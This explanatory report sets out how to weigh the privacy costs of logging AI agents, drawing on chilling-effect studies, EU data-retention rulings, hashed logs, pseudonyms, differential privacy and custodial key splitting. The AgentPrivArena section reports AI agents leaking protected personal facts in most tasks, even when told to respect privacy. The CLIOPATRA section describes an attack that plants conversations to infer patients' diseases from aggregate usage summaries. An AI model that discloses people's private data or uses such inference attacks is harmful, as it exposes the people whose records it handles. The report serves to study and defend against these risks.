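Investigators could solve 73 more frauds with the deployer's most detailed design than with no records, but they could solve 70 of those with only the link between orders and accounts. The other three cases therefore have to justify storing everything that 200,000 people told their agents. Comparing a mechanism with keeping nothing favours the most intrusive design, because it counts results that a more modest one would also have achieved.

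The assessor should compare the harm in the same way. If a deployer already needs the link for 90 days, the added harm of keeping it for 13 months is the exposure of ten more months of purchases. The assessor should judge each step in the table separately, because it may be reasonable to accept the first, hesitate over the second and reject the third.

"Nearly as well" has no fixed numerical meaning, and the three remaining victims may each have lost a great deal. The assessor should state what gap counts as small before seeing the results, because it is easy to pick a convenient threshold afterwards. Legal practice also separates this question from the weighing that follows. Saugmandsgaard Øe (2016), in *Tele2 Sverige and Others*, an opinion advising the EU's highest court on telephone records, examined strict necessity and proportionality under separate headings. Full conversations may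 be necessary to solve the last three frauds, because no milder design solves them, but the loss of privacy may still outweigh the benefit of solving them.

The comparison also depends on which alternatives the assessor considers. Deployers could easily leave out one that Chan and colleagues describe, monitoring agents in real time without storing logs. For example, a messaging service can delete a harmful message when a filter recognises it, without archiving everyone's messages. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024, some cloud companies already offered business customers language models without logging, subject to real-time checks for abuse.

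Real-time monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools. It could stop an agent from spending €900 when its limit is €500. It is much less suitable for detecting a fraud that looks like an ordinary purchase until the victim reads a bank statement. Monitoring and logging can be combined, so the assessor can compare live monitoring plus a small log with a large log alone.

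### Evidence that observation changes behaviour

Surveillance can cause harm even if nobody misuses the records, because people may avoid lawful activities when they think someone is watching. Researchers call this a chilling effect. One well-known test came after documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 that the NSA was monitoring internet users through a programme called PRISM.

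Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. The average fell from 2,775,709 views a month before the revelations to 2,249,095 afterwards, or by about 19%. A simple average can mislead if readership was already changing, so Penney also fitted a model with separate trends before and after June 2013:

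views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error

Here β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly trend before the revelations. "After" is 0 before the revelations and 1 afterwards, so β₂ measures a sudden change and β₃ measures a change in the trend. Penney estimated a sudden fall of 995,085 views, about a third of the May total, with no statistically significant change in the trend. Readership jumped in November 2012 and July 2014, probably because of fighting in Gaza, and Penney reported results with and without those months.

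Penney's survey of 415 people provided weaker support. Respondents rated how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average rating was 2.62, below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praised the study's careful method but noted that it counted only desktop views. Readers were gradually moving to phones, which could explain some of the fall in the average, though probably not a sudden drop.

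A more damaging criticism came out of a lawsuit that Wikipedia's parent foundation brought against the NSA. The *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), by a statistician hired by the US Department of Justice, responds to Penney's evidence. Salzberg found that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the revelations. Penney's model allowed for only one change, in June, so an earlier change would look like an effect of the June news. Salzberg suggested that the Boston Marathon bombing may have caused the April peak. Views through 2018 also showed no long-term decline from their level before the revelations.

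Readers don't have to trust Salzberg, who was a witness for the defendant's side, because the point about timing rests on the monthly counts. Penney's study still suggests a short-term effect, but it is weak evidence that the NSA revelations caused a lasting one. Other research from the period is consistent with a small or brief effect. A study of Google searches found a 5% fall in sensitive terms. According to Penney, Sören Preibusch's study of Bing searches and the anonymous browser Tor found changes that "faded quickly", and a 2013 experiment found little sign that the risk of embarrassment chilled behaviour.

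Chatbot users seem worried about privacy, but many still disclose a great deal. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Although 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, many discussed health, money or legal matters with ChatGPT. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of nearly 2,000 American adults in 2026 found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from close friends, parents or medical professionals. DuckDuckGo sells privacy tools, so it has an interest in the subject, but *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, also found that people overshared when a chatbot interviewed them on a sensitive topic.

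Nine of the women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried specifically about government access to conversations on subjects such as abortion. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that using a privacy panel had made them more cautious. One said they now remove or fake personal details before sending a prompt. These are statements about feelings and intentions. A stronger test would compare chatbot use before and after a publicised event, such as the 2025 order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats, but it would need usage figures from the deployer.

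Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that uncertainty about confidentiality can make users either censor themselves or disclose too much. A mechanism can therefore harm users even if they don't censor themselves, because people who wrongly believe a conversation is private may write more freely and so lose more if someone else reads it.

Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts who must work in public view lose some freedom to use judgement that outsiders cannot follow. A doctor who knows that patients' agents store medical letters might leave out a useful suspicion because it is hard to defend in writing. An assessor could look for this effect by comparing a clinic's letters from before and after it started accepting agents.

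### Five European rulings on telephone and internet records

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has repeatedly ruled on whether governments may require companies to keep records about everyone because a few of those records will prove useful. A 2006 directive made telecoms companies store data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. It did not cover the content of communications.

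In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU declared the directive invalid. It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the data could help. But it found that the interference went beyond what was strictly necessary, because the directive covered everybody, including people with no connection to crime, and did not adequately limit who could obtain the data or how they could use them. The Court also thought retention was likely to make people feel under constant surveillance, and it took this into account without requiring proof that they had changed their behaviour.

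Some countries kept similar national laws. In *Tele 2 Sverige* (2016), often called Tele2/Watson, the Court ruled that EU countries could not make companies retain all users' traffic and location data to fight crime. Traffic data are details of a communication, such as its time and recipient. Governments could still order targeted retention, for example of data on people with a link to serious crime. The Court did not follow Saugmandsgaard Øe's advice that a general duty could be lawful with strict safeguards.

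The 2020 La Quadrature du Net ruling distinguished between types of data and between purposes. An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection.

| Data kept about everyone | Purpose that could justify keeping them in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | A serious, current or foreseeable threat to national security, for a limited time |
| IP addresses of the source of a connection | Serious crime or a serious threat to public security, for a limited time |
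| Subscribers' names and similar identity data | Crime in general |

The CJEU (2022) kept to this approach in the case of a man convicted of murder in Ireland, where telephone records were part of the evidence. It refused to treat serious crime as equivalent to a threat to national security, so the usefulness of such records in one grave case was not enough to justify keeping them for everyone.

In April 2024, the Court accepted broader use of IP addresses. The case concerned Hadopi, a French authority that pursued online copyright infringement. According to the Court's press release, *Combating criminal offences and interference with fundamental rights* (2024), rightholders collected IP addresses that appeared to have been used to share protected works. Hadopi then asked internet providers to match each address with a customer's name. It could warn the customer and refer the most serious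 cases to prosecutors.

The ruling, *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), allowed such a system if providers stored IP addresses, names, and traffic and location data in strictly separate sets. Officials could use the match only to identify a suspect. They could not track the person's other website visits, and they could disclose what the person had consulted only when referring the matter to prosecutors. Before officials could link a repeat offender's name to the titles of the shared works, a court or an independent body had to approve it, and that approval could not be entirely automated. An independent body also had to review the system regularly.

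### Why separation changed the verdict

These limits mattered because the seriousness of the intrusion depends on what someone can learn by combining the data. A name linked to an IP address identifies a customer. If an official can also link the address to every site the customer visited, the official may learn about an illness, a religion or a political interest. The Court reasoned that reliably separating the data prevents officials from learning such details, which makes the intrusion less serious. A less important purpose, such as fighting ordinary crime, can then justify it.

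An agent identifier is the closest AI equivalent. Suppose a shop reports a fraudulent order and gives the deployer the identifier attached to it. The deployer can look up one account without opening the conversations or revealing the person's purchases elsewhere. If the deployer stores the table of accounts separately and answers only this kind of request, the arrangement resembles the one the Court accepted. The assessor also needs to know what technical limits prevent the deployer from joining the records, because a written promise to keep them separate would not be enough.

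The analogy is much weaker for full conversations. Telecoms records can be separated into a name, an address and a list of connections, but a single prompt may contain a name, a diagnosis and someone else's secrets in one sentence. Storing the account name separately would not remove those details. The European rulings on general retention therefore cannot justify a similar archive of conversations, which would expose content that the 2006 directive left out.

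Hadopi's investigations started with an address and a suspected offence, whereas a company that practises proactive referral searches conversations for grounds to suspect someone, so it reads, at least by machine, the words of many people whom nobody suspects.

The legal setting differs too. The CJEU judged laws that required or allowed retention, while many deployers keep AI logs for their own purposes. The GDPR limits those choices in the EU, but an American deployer may also face an order from an American court. The rulings help with reasoning about AI records, but they do not decide whether a particular log is legal.

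### Collecting more where the risk is higher

Chan and colleagues propose collecting more information as the risk of an agent's activity rises. They suggest, for instance, that agents trading on financial markets could face monitoring at least as strict as the rules for human traders. The comparison has several strengths. Traders choose to enter a regulated market where they can harm strangers by manipulating prices. The regulator also needs their identities to add up their positions across brokers, and people who trade only small amounts fall below its reporting threshold.

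On this view, an agent that moves millions of euros should leave a detailed record, while one that orders groceries should leave very little. This is a good answer to the fear that oversight requires watching everyone, and it links the intrusion to a harm an assessor can name.

Thresholds are hard to apply to agents. Someone has to count small transactions to know when their total becomes large. If a central authority does the counting, it also needs records about everybody below the threshold. Deployers could instead keep the count and report only the users who exceed it, but a person who used several deployers could stay below each one's limit. An agent could also divide a large order among other agents it started. Linking those agents to one user would prevent this, but would require an identifier that reveals more about the user.

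Some risks also become visible too late for a simple threshold. Chan and colleagues note that harm from agents may appear only after a long time, and that some logs may have to outlast the agents themselves. This could justify keeping a recruiter's records for years to reveal bias in hiring, but it gives no reason to keep a household's shopping records that long.

### The case against keeping general records

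Opponents of general records can accept that the present rules are good and the present deployer is honest, but still worry that a record may outlast both. A new government can criminalise something that was legal when a user described it, and a new owner can change a company's policy. The women who feared that abortion questions could attract the police were worried about this kind of use.

The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations overrode OpenAI's deletion policy, showing how quickly a rule can change. An opinion article in The Hill concluded from this that privacy policies are not self-enforcing. EFF warned that companies can sell retained data, hackers can steal it and police can obtain it. Lubbe and Epstein (2025) worry that people use chatbots for therapy although the transcripts lack the legal privilege that protects a therapist's notes.

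Courts can also change the safeguards they impose. In 2020, the CJEU allowed general retention of IP addresses only for serious purposes. In 2024, it allowed such retention for fighting crime in general, provided that different categories of data were kept separate. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes the later ruling as a partial departure from the Court's strict approach. The Court gave reasons for the change, but users whose data companies had already stored under the earlier rule had no control over the change.

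Keeping records for less time lowers the risk that they will be opened to someone users did not expect. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a new law, owner or court order will open a deployer's records in this way. A record kept for ten years then has about a 10% chance of being exposed (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096), while one kept for 90 days has about a 0.25% chance. These figures are invented, but shorter retention reduces the risk under any similar assumption.

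Deleting conversations quickly reduces the surveillance risk but does not eliminate it, because an authority can order the deployer to stop deleting. A deployer that has never stored conversations has no past ones to hand over. An authority could still order it to start recording, but that order would cover only future conversations.

Keeping no records can also harm people. A fraud victim may never discover who took the money, and a wrongly accused user may have no evidence of innocence. Preventing these harms can justify a narrow record, such as a link between an order and an account that the deployer deletes after a short period. It is a much weaker justification for storing whole conversations in case someone finds a use for them. Such storage fails the first question, so the assessor doesn't need to estimate what a future government might do.

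### Who gains and who pays

In *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to the idea of balancing liberty against security. A government may reduce the liberty of a minority to make the majority feel safer, whereas the image of balance suggests that everyone gives up a little liberty in return for more safety. Waldron also warned that giving the state more power is itself dangerous, and that a visible sacrifice of liberty may produce no real security.

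Proactive referral can distribute its burdens in this way. Suppose a company's chatbot has ten million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. The company's detection software finds nine of them but also flags one in every 1,000 other users. The company has to review about 10,000 innocent people, or more than 1,100 for each attacker it finds. If reviewers wrongly refer 1% of them, the police will receive reports on about 100 innocent people.

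With these invented figures, the total benefit could still be large if a referral prevented a massacre. But the 100 people would not be a random sample of the public. They would probably include novelists who write about violence, people who confide frightening thoughts, and people who speak in ways the software misunderstands. Everyone else would get some protection with little burden. Averaging over all users would make the burden look tiny, just as an overall survey percentage can hide one group's objection that value dams would detect.

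An assessor should list the gains and harms for each group before adding them up. The assessor can then ask whether the group that is harmed had any say, whether it can challenge mistakes, and whether those who benefit could take on more of the burden. For example, the company could pay for more careful human review instead of leaving innocent users to suffer the consequences of cheap review.

Sometimes a deployer can reimburse victims instead of surveilling users. In the fraud table, investigators solved three more cases with full conversations than with the next design. If each victim lost €2,000, the deployer could reimburse all three for €6,000 a year, or three cents per user, and avoid storing the conversations of 200,000 people. The fraudsters would escape, which might encourage others, so the deployer would have to check whether fraud increased. A lost life can't be reimbursed, so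 a more intrusive mechanism may be justified for threats to life if it can be shown to prevent the harm.

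## Limiting who can use the records and for what

A deployer that links orders to accounts so that investigators can solve frauds also holds a list of what each user bought. Approving the link for fraud inquiries does not stop someone from using the same list to advertise or to find everyone who ordered a particular book. Controls can make such uses harder by changing what the record contains, how easily it can be traced to a person, who receives it, under what conditions, or how long it is kept.

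### Replacing inputs with hashes

Nobody can misuse a detail that the deployer never recorded, but an auditor may still need proof of the instructions an agent received. As a compromise, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for AI agents that stores hashes of inputs and outputs instead of their text. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted the proposal to the IETF as an individual draft and revised it on 19 August 2026.

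Each record gives the time, the agent's identifier, the type of action and the outcome. Instead of the prompt, it can hold the prompt's hash, a 64-character code that the public function SHA-256 computes from the text. Each record also contains a hash of the whole previous record, so if someone alters an entry, the next one no longer matches it. In systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the agent may not move money or change an outside system until the authorisation is recorded, so an auditor can see that the authorisation came before the action.

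This format still allows a good deal of oversight. In the washing machine dispute, the user could provide the prompt with its €500 limit, and an auditor could hash it and find the same code in the log.

Hashing doesn't hide data that is easy to guess. Suppose a record holds the hash of a patient's birth date. A century has about 36,500 dates, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in well under a second, so anyone who obtains the log can find the one that matches. If the agent sent a clinic a birth date and one of 1,000 appointment times in a known format, there are 36.5 million combinations, which the laptop could hash in about a minute. Sharif's statement that one of the hashes in the format "cannot be reversed to recover the original data" is therefore true if the data is a long letter, but not if it is a birth date.

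The deployer could add a long random number to each input before hashing it and give the user the only copy. Nobody else could then test guesses about the input against the hash until the user revealed the number in a dispute. Adding a secret key held by the deployer instead would stop outsiders, but not the deployer's own staff.

Other fields remain readable. Sharif's format requires the name of each tool the agent calls and allows the address of the tool's server, so a log might hide the mother's name in the hospital booking but show that the agent contacted a memory clinic at 09:14. Sharif also recommends an identifier that survives restarts, which for a household's agent can identify the household much as a name would. Both Sharif's first version, from March, and the revision let a deployer keep the full text in a separate system for debugging, linked to the log by record number. An assessor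 who receives a log with hashed fields should ask whether a separate full-text copy exists.

### A different pseudonym for each service

A deployer can also make a record harder to trace to a person. In the pharmacy example, the agent needed a different identifier for each company. The deployer can calculate these from one secret key:

pseudonym = HMAC(key, account and service)

HMAC is a standard way to mix a key into a hash. The account u-48213 might appear to the pharmacy as 7f3a and to the job site as c21e (real codes are much longer). The pharmacy receives 7f3a every time, so it can recognise a returning agent and block it after abuse. Neither company can calculate the other's code without the key, so they cannot use these codes to match their records.

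The deployer can still trace a suspect. If the pharmacy reports a forged prescription from 7f3a, the deployer calculates each account's code for that pharmacy until one matches. With 200,000 accounts, this takes about a second.

Anyone who steals the key and the list of accounts can do the same for every service and join all the records, including old ones. The deployer can limit the damage by changing the key every few months and destroying the old one, but then it can no longer trace older reports. Someone also has to decide what counts as one service, because a company that owns both a pharmacy and a job site could register them together and receive the same code for both.

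### Proving a permission without a name

A deployer can always trace a pseudonym to its user. Anonymous credentials prevent this by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In a toy example, someone wants to prove that they know a secret number, which is 7. Everyone else knows only that 2 raised to the secret number leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23.

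1. The user's software picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The service replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The software answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25.
4. The service checks that 2²⁵ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 8.

The service cannot work out the 7 from the answer because it does not know the random 4. (With numbers this small, it could find the secret by trial, so real systems use enormous ones.)

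In this version, the public number 13 would still identify the user. With an anonymous credential, the user proves that they hold a valid signature from an issuer, such as a newspaper's subscription office, without showing the signature. Thousands of subscribers have such a signature, and the software produces a new proof for each visit, so neither the website nor the issuer can tell from the proof who is visiting.

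The newspaper can still turn away agents without a subscription, but nobody can trace a subscriber who abuses the permission or lends it to friends. Anonymous credentials therefore suit reading an article much better than making a payment. They also protect users poorly when few people fit the description that the proof reveals. A proof that the user is a subscriber over 90 in a certain village may describe only one person.

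People who sign photographs face a similar choice. C2PA's current certificates for content credentials let the issuer recognise every signature. Paquin compares four ways to protect the signer.

| Way of signing | Can viewers link two pictures? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Does C2PA's current standard support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse one self-made certificate | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
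| Use a new certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sign with an anonymous credential | No | No | No |
| Sign normally, then hide the certificate behind a zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Partly |

A self-made certificate suits an artist who works under a pseudonym, but no outside body vouches for it. Google issues a new certificate for each picture taken on its Pixel 10 phones. This stops viewers from linking pictures to each other, but a government that can compel the issuer could still link them. Paquin built prototypes of the two stronger options. In the last option, software replaces the certificate with a proof that it was valid and came from a trusted issuer. Current checking programs would have to be changed to read the result.

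With either of the stronger options, a news agency could confirm that a war photograph came from one of its photographers but could not identify which photographer, even under a court order. If the photographer had staged the scene, the agency would know that one of its own people had deceived it but could not tell whom to dismiss.

### Choosing what each recipient sees

Chan and colleagues propose limiting the granularity and quantity of agent records that each recipient gets to the minimum that a legitimate purpose requires. Granularity is the level of detail: totals, records without identities, or identifiable records. A recipient could get all of the records, only those that match an approved search, or only specific ones that it has given a compelling reason to see.

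A researcher studying how often agents overspend may need only totals. An engineer repairing a fault could search records that don't identify anyone, and a fraud investigator could request one identifiable record. Chan and colleagues suggest that an outside adjudicator could approve such requests. They also mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data.

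Small requests can add up to mass access. An investigator who obtains 50 accounts a day will have 18,250 after a year, even if each request looked reasonable, so the adjudicator should also limit the total.

A deployer can also leave the records with someone else. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a misuse-detection service for businesses that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. This protects a company's secrets from its AI supplier but may not reassure the company's staff, who may have more reason to fear their employer than Anthropic.

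A signed receipt, like the one for the washing machine, leaves the record with the user. The deployer keeps only a hash, made with a random number that it stores only in the receipt. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to trace each consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. The paper found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. A receipt helps meet all three, at least for purchases.

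Users may lose their phones or show only the receipts that help them. If the deployer numbers the receipts, a gap shows that one is missing but not what it contained. A fraudster has no reason to keep any, so receipts cannot replace the deployer's link between orders and accounts.

### Counting conversations without reading them

Companies and researchers often want to know how people use an AI system in general. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built partly for this purpose. The tool works in five steps.

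1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
3. It discards clusters with too few conversations or users.
4. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence description of each remaining cluster, using a sample of the answers.
5. Another model scores each description for privacy.

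The tool, now called Anthropic Insights, can answer some questions of public interest. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations, in which about 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. The second figure represents at most about five conversations, so detected violations were rare, but the figure is a poor estimate of their exact rate.

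Outsiders have also used it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, each of which received totals and descriptions from about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that people gave Claude consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations it studied. Anthropic says errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations themselves. The company withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the categories misleading, according to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

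Privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results and could not. However, according to the appendix, subtraction can reveal a total the tool has suppressed. If a table covers 100 conversations and shows low frustration in 70 and medium in 29, frustration in the remaining one must be high.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, demonstrated a more serious weakness on their own copy of the system. They mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from a public dataset. They assumed an attacker who knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom and could add conversations to the sample. With Claude models, the attacker learned the patient's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess. The risk was lower in larger samples. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, an attacker who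 answered only when certain named a disease in 2% of cases and was always correct.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, partly because it publishes the sampling dates only after a study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the tool to more researchers gives more people the knowledge and motive to try. Their experiment shows that combining several imperfect filters does not guarantee protection, though it does not show that anyone has attacked the live system.

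### How differential privacy hides one person

Differential privacy offers a guarantee by adding random noise to published results. Its strength depends on a number called ε (epsilon). For every possible result,

probability with the person's record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same limit applies the other way round. Suppose a deployer publishes how many users in a town asked about a certain illness. The true number is 12 if it includes a particular neighbour and 11 if it does not. Someone who knows about the other 11 could learn the neighbour's secret from an exact count.

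The deployer instead adds a random whole number. The number is 0 with probability 1/3, 1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, 2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at each step.

| Published count | Probability if the true count is 11 | Probability if the true count is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 11 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 12 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 13 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

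In every row, one probability is twice the other, so e^ε is 2 and ε is about 0.69. An observer who thought there was an even chance that the neighbour had asked about the illness can be at most two-thirds sure after seeing the count. Planting conversations does not help an attacker, because it raises both possible counts by a number they already know.

The published count is within 2 of the truth five times out of six. An error of 2 is large for a count of 12 but trivial for one of 12,000. The protection weakens each time the deployer answers the same question with fresh noise. After ten answers, the factor of 2 could grow to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The deployer therefore has to limit how much it reveals in total. It also has to limit how much one user with hundreds of conversations can add to a count.

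Descriptions are harder to protect than counts because a model may copy a private detail into its text. *Urania* (2025) introduced the first differentially private method for summarising chatbot conversations, which outputs only keywords that several conversations share. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) tests a method of this type, in which a model writes each description from public keywords and a noisy count without seeing any conversation. These methods lose detail, so if three people were using an agent for a new kind of fraud, their conversations would probably leave no visible trace in the results.

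Aggregates also cannot settle an individual complaint. Suppose a deployer reports that its agents exceed the user's spending limit in 0.3% of purchases. The person with the €900 washing machine cannot learn from this figure whether their purchase was one of them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. With differential privacy, the result must be almost equally likely whether or not the washing machine is in the data, so the buyer cannot use it to check their purchase and needs a receipt or a log entry instead.

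### When a mechanism enforces the rule

A deployer can also attach conditions to access, but a condition that exists only as an instruction may have little effect. Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *AgentPrivArena* with agents built on five language models. Each agent carried out 389 tasks using real e-mail, calendar, chat and similar software filled with invented records. The researchers counted a leak if at least two of three language models judged that the agent's final action disclosed a protected fact.

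Without any protection, the agents leaked information in 46.8% of the tasks, and with a general instruction to respect privacy they still did so in 43.0%. An auditing program was then added that uses a language model to list what the agent has read by sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. Before the agent sends anything, the program checks it against a privacy rule and lets it pass, makes it less specific or blocks it. With a rule based on contextual integrity, leaks fell to 17.8%, while the agents' average helpfulness hardly changed.

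Wang and Zhang also tested three rules, both as instructions to the agents and as limits enforced by the program. The rules restricted sharing based on whether the information suited the recipient (contextual integrity), identified somebody else, or was required for the task. Across four of the models, the average leak rate was 40.7% with instructions alone and 21.7% with enforcement. The wording of the rule mattered more under enforcement, where the contextual integrity rule did better than the rule about identifying people by 9.5 percentage points.

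The experiment added a second model, a structured list and the power to block messages all at once, so it does not show which part of the program produced the benefit. No human has checked the judges' verdicts. The program also missed 29.5% of the protected facts that the agents read, and it lets a message through if the check fails. It did little to stop agents from reading too much. They encountered 79.2% of the protected facts without it and 74.2% with it, so a deployer that kept a full log would still store most of those facts.

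Thornton and colleagues place the control earlier, in a fixed program that decides which documents an assistant may open. The program followed its written policy in all 2,520 test cases. When language models instead of people wrote the lists of permitted readers, the worst model got the list right for only 23% of the documents. When a model labelled the same documents five times with the same request, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the model and its settings. People should therefore write the access rules, even if software applies them.

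### Records that several custodians must open

Some records should stay closed unless several people agree to open them. The deployer can encrypt such a record and split the key among custodians, such as itself, a consumer organisation and a retired judge, so that any two together can open it.

Suppose the key is 17. The deployer secretly chooses another number, 5, and gives the three custodians 22 (17 + 5), 27 (17 + 10) and 32 (17 + 15). The first and third custodians can compare 22 with 32, work out that the numbers rise by 5 at each step, and subtract 5 from 22 to get 17. Someone who holds only the 22 can't work out the key, because any key is possible with a suitable step. Real systems use the remainders of very large numbers.

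Splitting a record's decryption key among three custodians, any two of whom can open the record together, allows investigation of a proven fraud while preventing a single employee from browsing. If each custodian had a 5% chance of wrongly agreeing to open a record and decided independently, two or more would agree in only about 0.7% of cases. But custodians who share an employer or answer to the same court do not decide independently. The deployer should also give each record its own key, because otherwise opening one would open them all, and must not keep an unencrypted copy. If two custodians lose their shares of a key, nobody can open the record, even to help a victim.

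The deployer can monitor authorised users by recording every search they make of its logs. Each entry should show who searched, when, for what, with whose approval, and how many records they received. An outside body should hold a copy of these entries so that the searchers cannot alter it. The deployer can also plant accounts of invented people, whom nobody has a reason to look up, and investigate any search that opens one.

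A search log is useful only if someone reads it and can act on it. Entries such as "investigation" are too vague to show why someone ran a search, and if staff export a thousand records, the log won't include their searches of the copy. The log also needs protection, because a query for a named patient at a memory clinic reveals almost as much as the patient's record.

### Deletion schedules

A deletion schedule sets how long each part of a record is kept. A deployer might delete conversations after a day and the link between orders and accounts after 90 days, but keep yearly totals indefinitely. It can encrypt each month's records with a separate key and destroy that key when the records are due for deletion, so that copies in forgotten backups become unreadable too.

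Under a deletion schedule, investigators keep what they need for ordinary complaints but lose the evidence of a fraud that the victim notices after a year. Deletion schedules also fail when a recipient has kept a copy or when the deployer describes its retention loosely. For example, Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google's "no-logging" option for language models kept logs for 72 hours.

Sharif recommends keeping records for at least 12 months in high-risk systems, twice the AI Act's minimum, and six months in others. A deployer that adopted the format for a booking agent could therefore store more than the law requires.

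When a person asks for erasure, Sharif's format replaces the record with a "tombstone", which keeps its number, its time and its place in the chain but not its content. The August revision adds an optional fingerprint, a hash of the full content, and recommends keeping it in the tombstone to prove that the content once existed. If the content was a short form with a birth date, someone could still recover it by hashing guesses until one matched, so the erasure would be incomplete. Pages of the model's reasoning would be hard to recover this way. Adding a random number to the content before hashing would protect both, if the deployer deleted the number along with the content.

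### Function creep

Function creep is the gradual use of records for purposes other than those that justified collecting them. It usually begins with a reasonable request. For example, a team that already has records collected to detect fraud might want to use them to find customers who return too many goods, and later an insurer might ask for the same list.

Using records for a new purpose can also mean storing them for longer. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let consumers choose whether the company could use their conversations to improve its models, with storage for five years if they agreed.

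Some tools need checking because they serve two purposes from the start, even though this is not function creep. Anthropic Insights is used both to study general usage and to find misuse. Anthropic says it routinely shares the aggregated data with its enforcement team when the tool reveals violations of its rules. Aggregated data exposes far less than conversations do, but an assessor asked to approve such a tool for research should examine its use in enforcement separately.

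The warning sign of function creep is a growing share of searches that do not cite the original purpose. For example, all 40 searches in January might include a fraud report number, while 60 of the 200 in December do not. The deployer can prevent this by making the search tool reject any request without a valid report number, and by requiring a new assessment before the tool accepts another kind of reason.

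### Court orders and new owners

A deployer that intends to keep its promises can still be ordered to break them, as the ChatGPT litigation showed. The warning sign of compelled disclosure is an order that identifies records by topic, phrase or group of users instead of by account, or an order to stop deleting records. Where the law allows, deployers can publish the number and type of orders they receive so that outsiders can notice when such orders appear.

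Placing custodians in different countries can make a broad order harder to carry out, and receipts reduce what the deployer has to hand over. But a court may be able to order the custodians and users to cooperate, so these controls work best on a log that holds little to begin with.

A change of ownership can undo controls without any court involvement. A buyer can rewrite the access rules and keep records longer before deleting them. If it already owns a shop that deals with the agents, it can also use the deployer's key to match the shop's pseudonyms to accounts. A privacy policy is a warning sign if it lists user records among the assets the company may transfer but doesn't bind the buyer to the old limits. The deployer can give independent custodians a contract that stays in force after a sale and requires them to destroy their key shares if the new owner rejects those limits.

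### One body with all the keys

Controls that look separate may all depend on the same organisation. In AGTP-LOG, a log design submitted to the IETF (2026), the platform that operates the log signs each entry so that an agent cannot forge its own history. This is better than letting the agent keep its own records, but the operator can still sign a false entry. Similarly, if a deployer runs the log, holds the pseudonym key, approves searches and reviews the search log, nobody else can stop it from misusing the records.

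The EU's highest court accepted the French copyright system partly because it required strict separation of the data sets. That separation would give little protection if one administrator had the password to each set. If any employee can open a complete record alone, that is a warning sign. An assessor can check by creating a test account and asking an employee to find the name, orders and conversations linked to it without help.

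## A complete assessment of a consumer agent service

The deployer and figures in this case are invented. The deployer runs agents that shop, book and fill in forms for two million people. To make the agents accountable, it proposes to give each user one permanent identifier, keep full logs for five years, and show the trace of each task to every service in the chain. The agents take 40 million recorded actions a month. About 400 harmful incidents a year need investigation, and people report 95% of them within 90 days.

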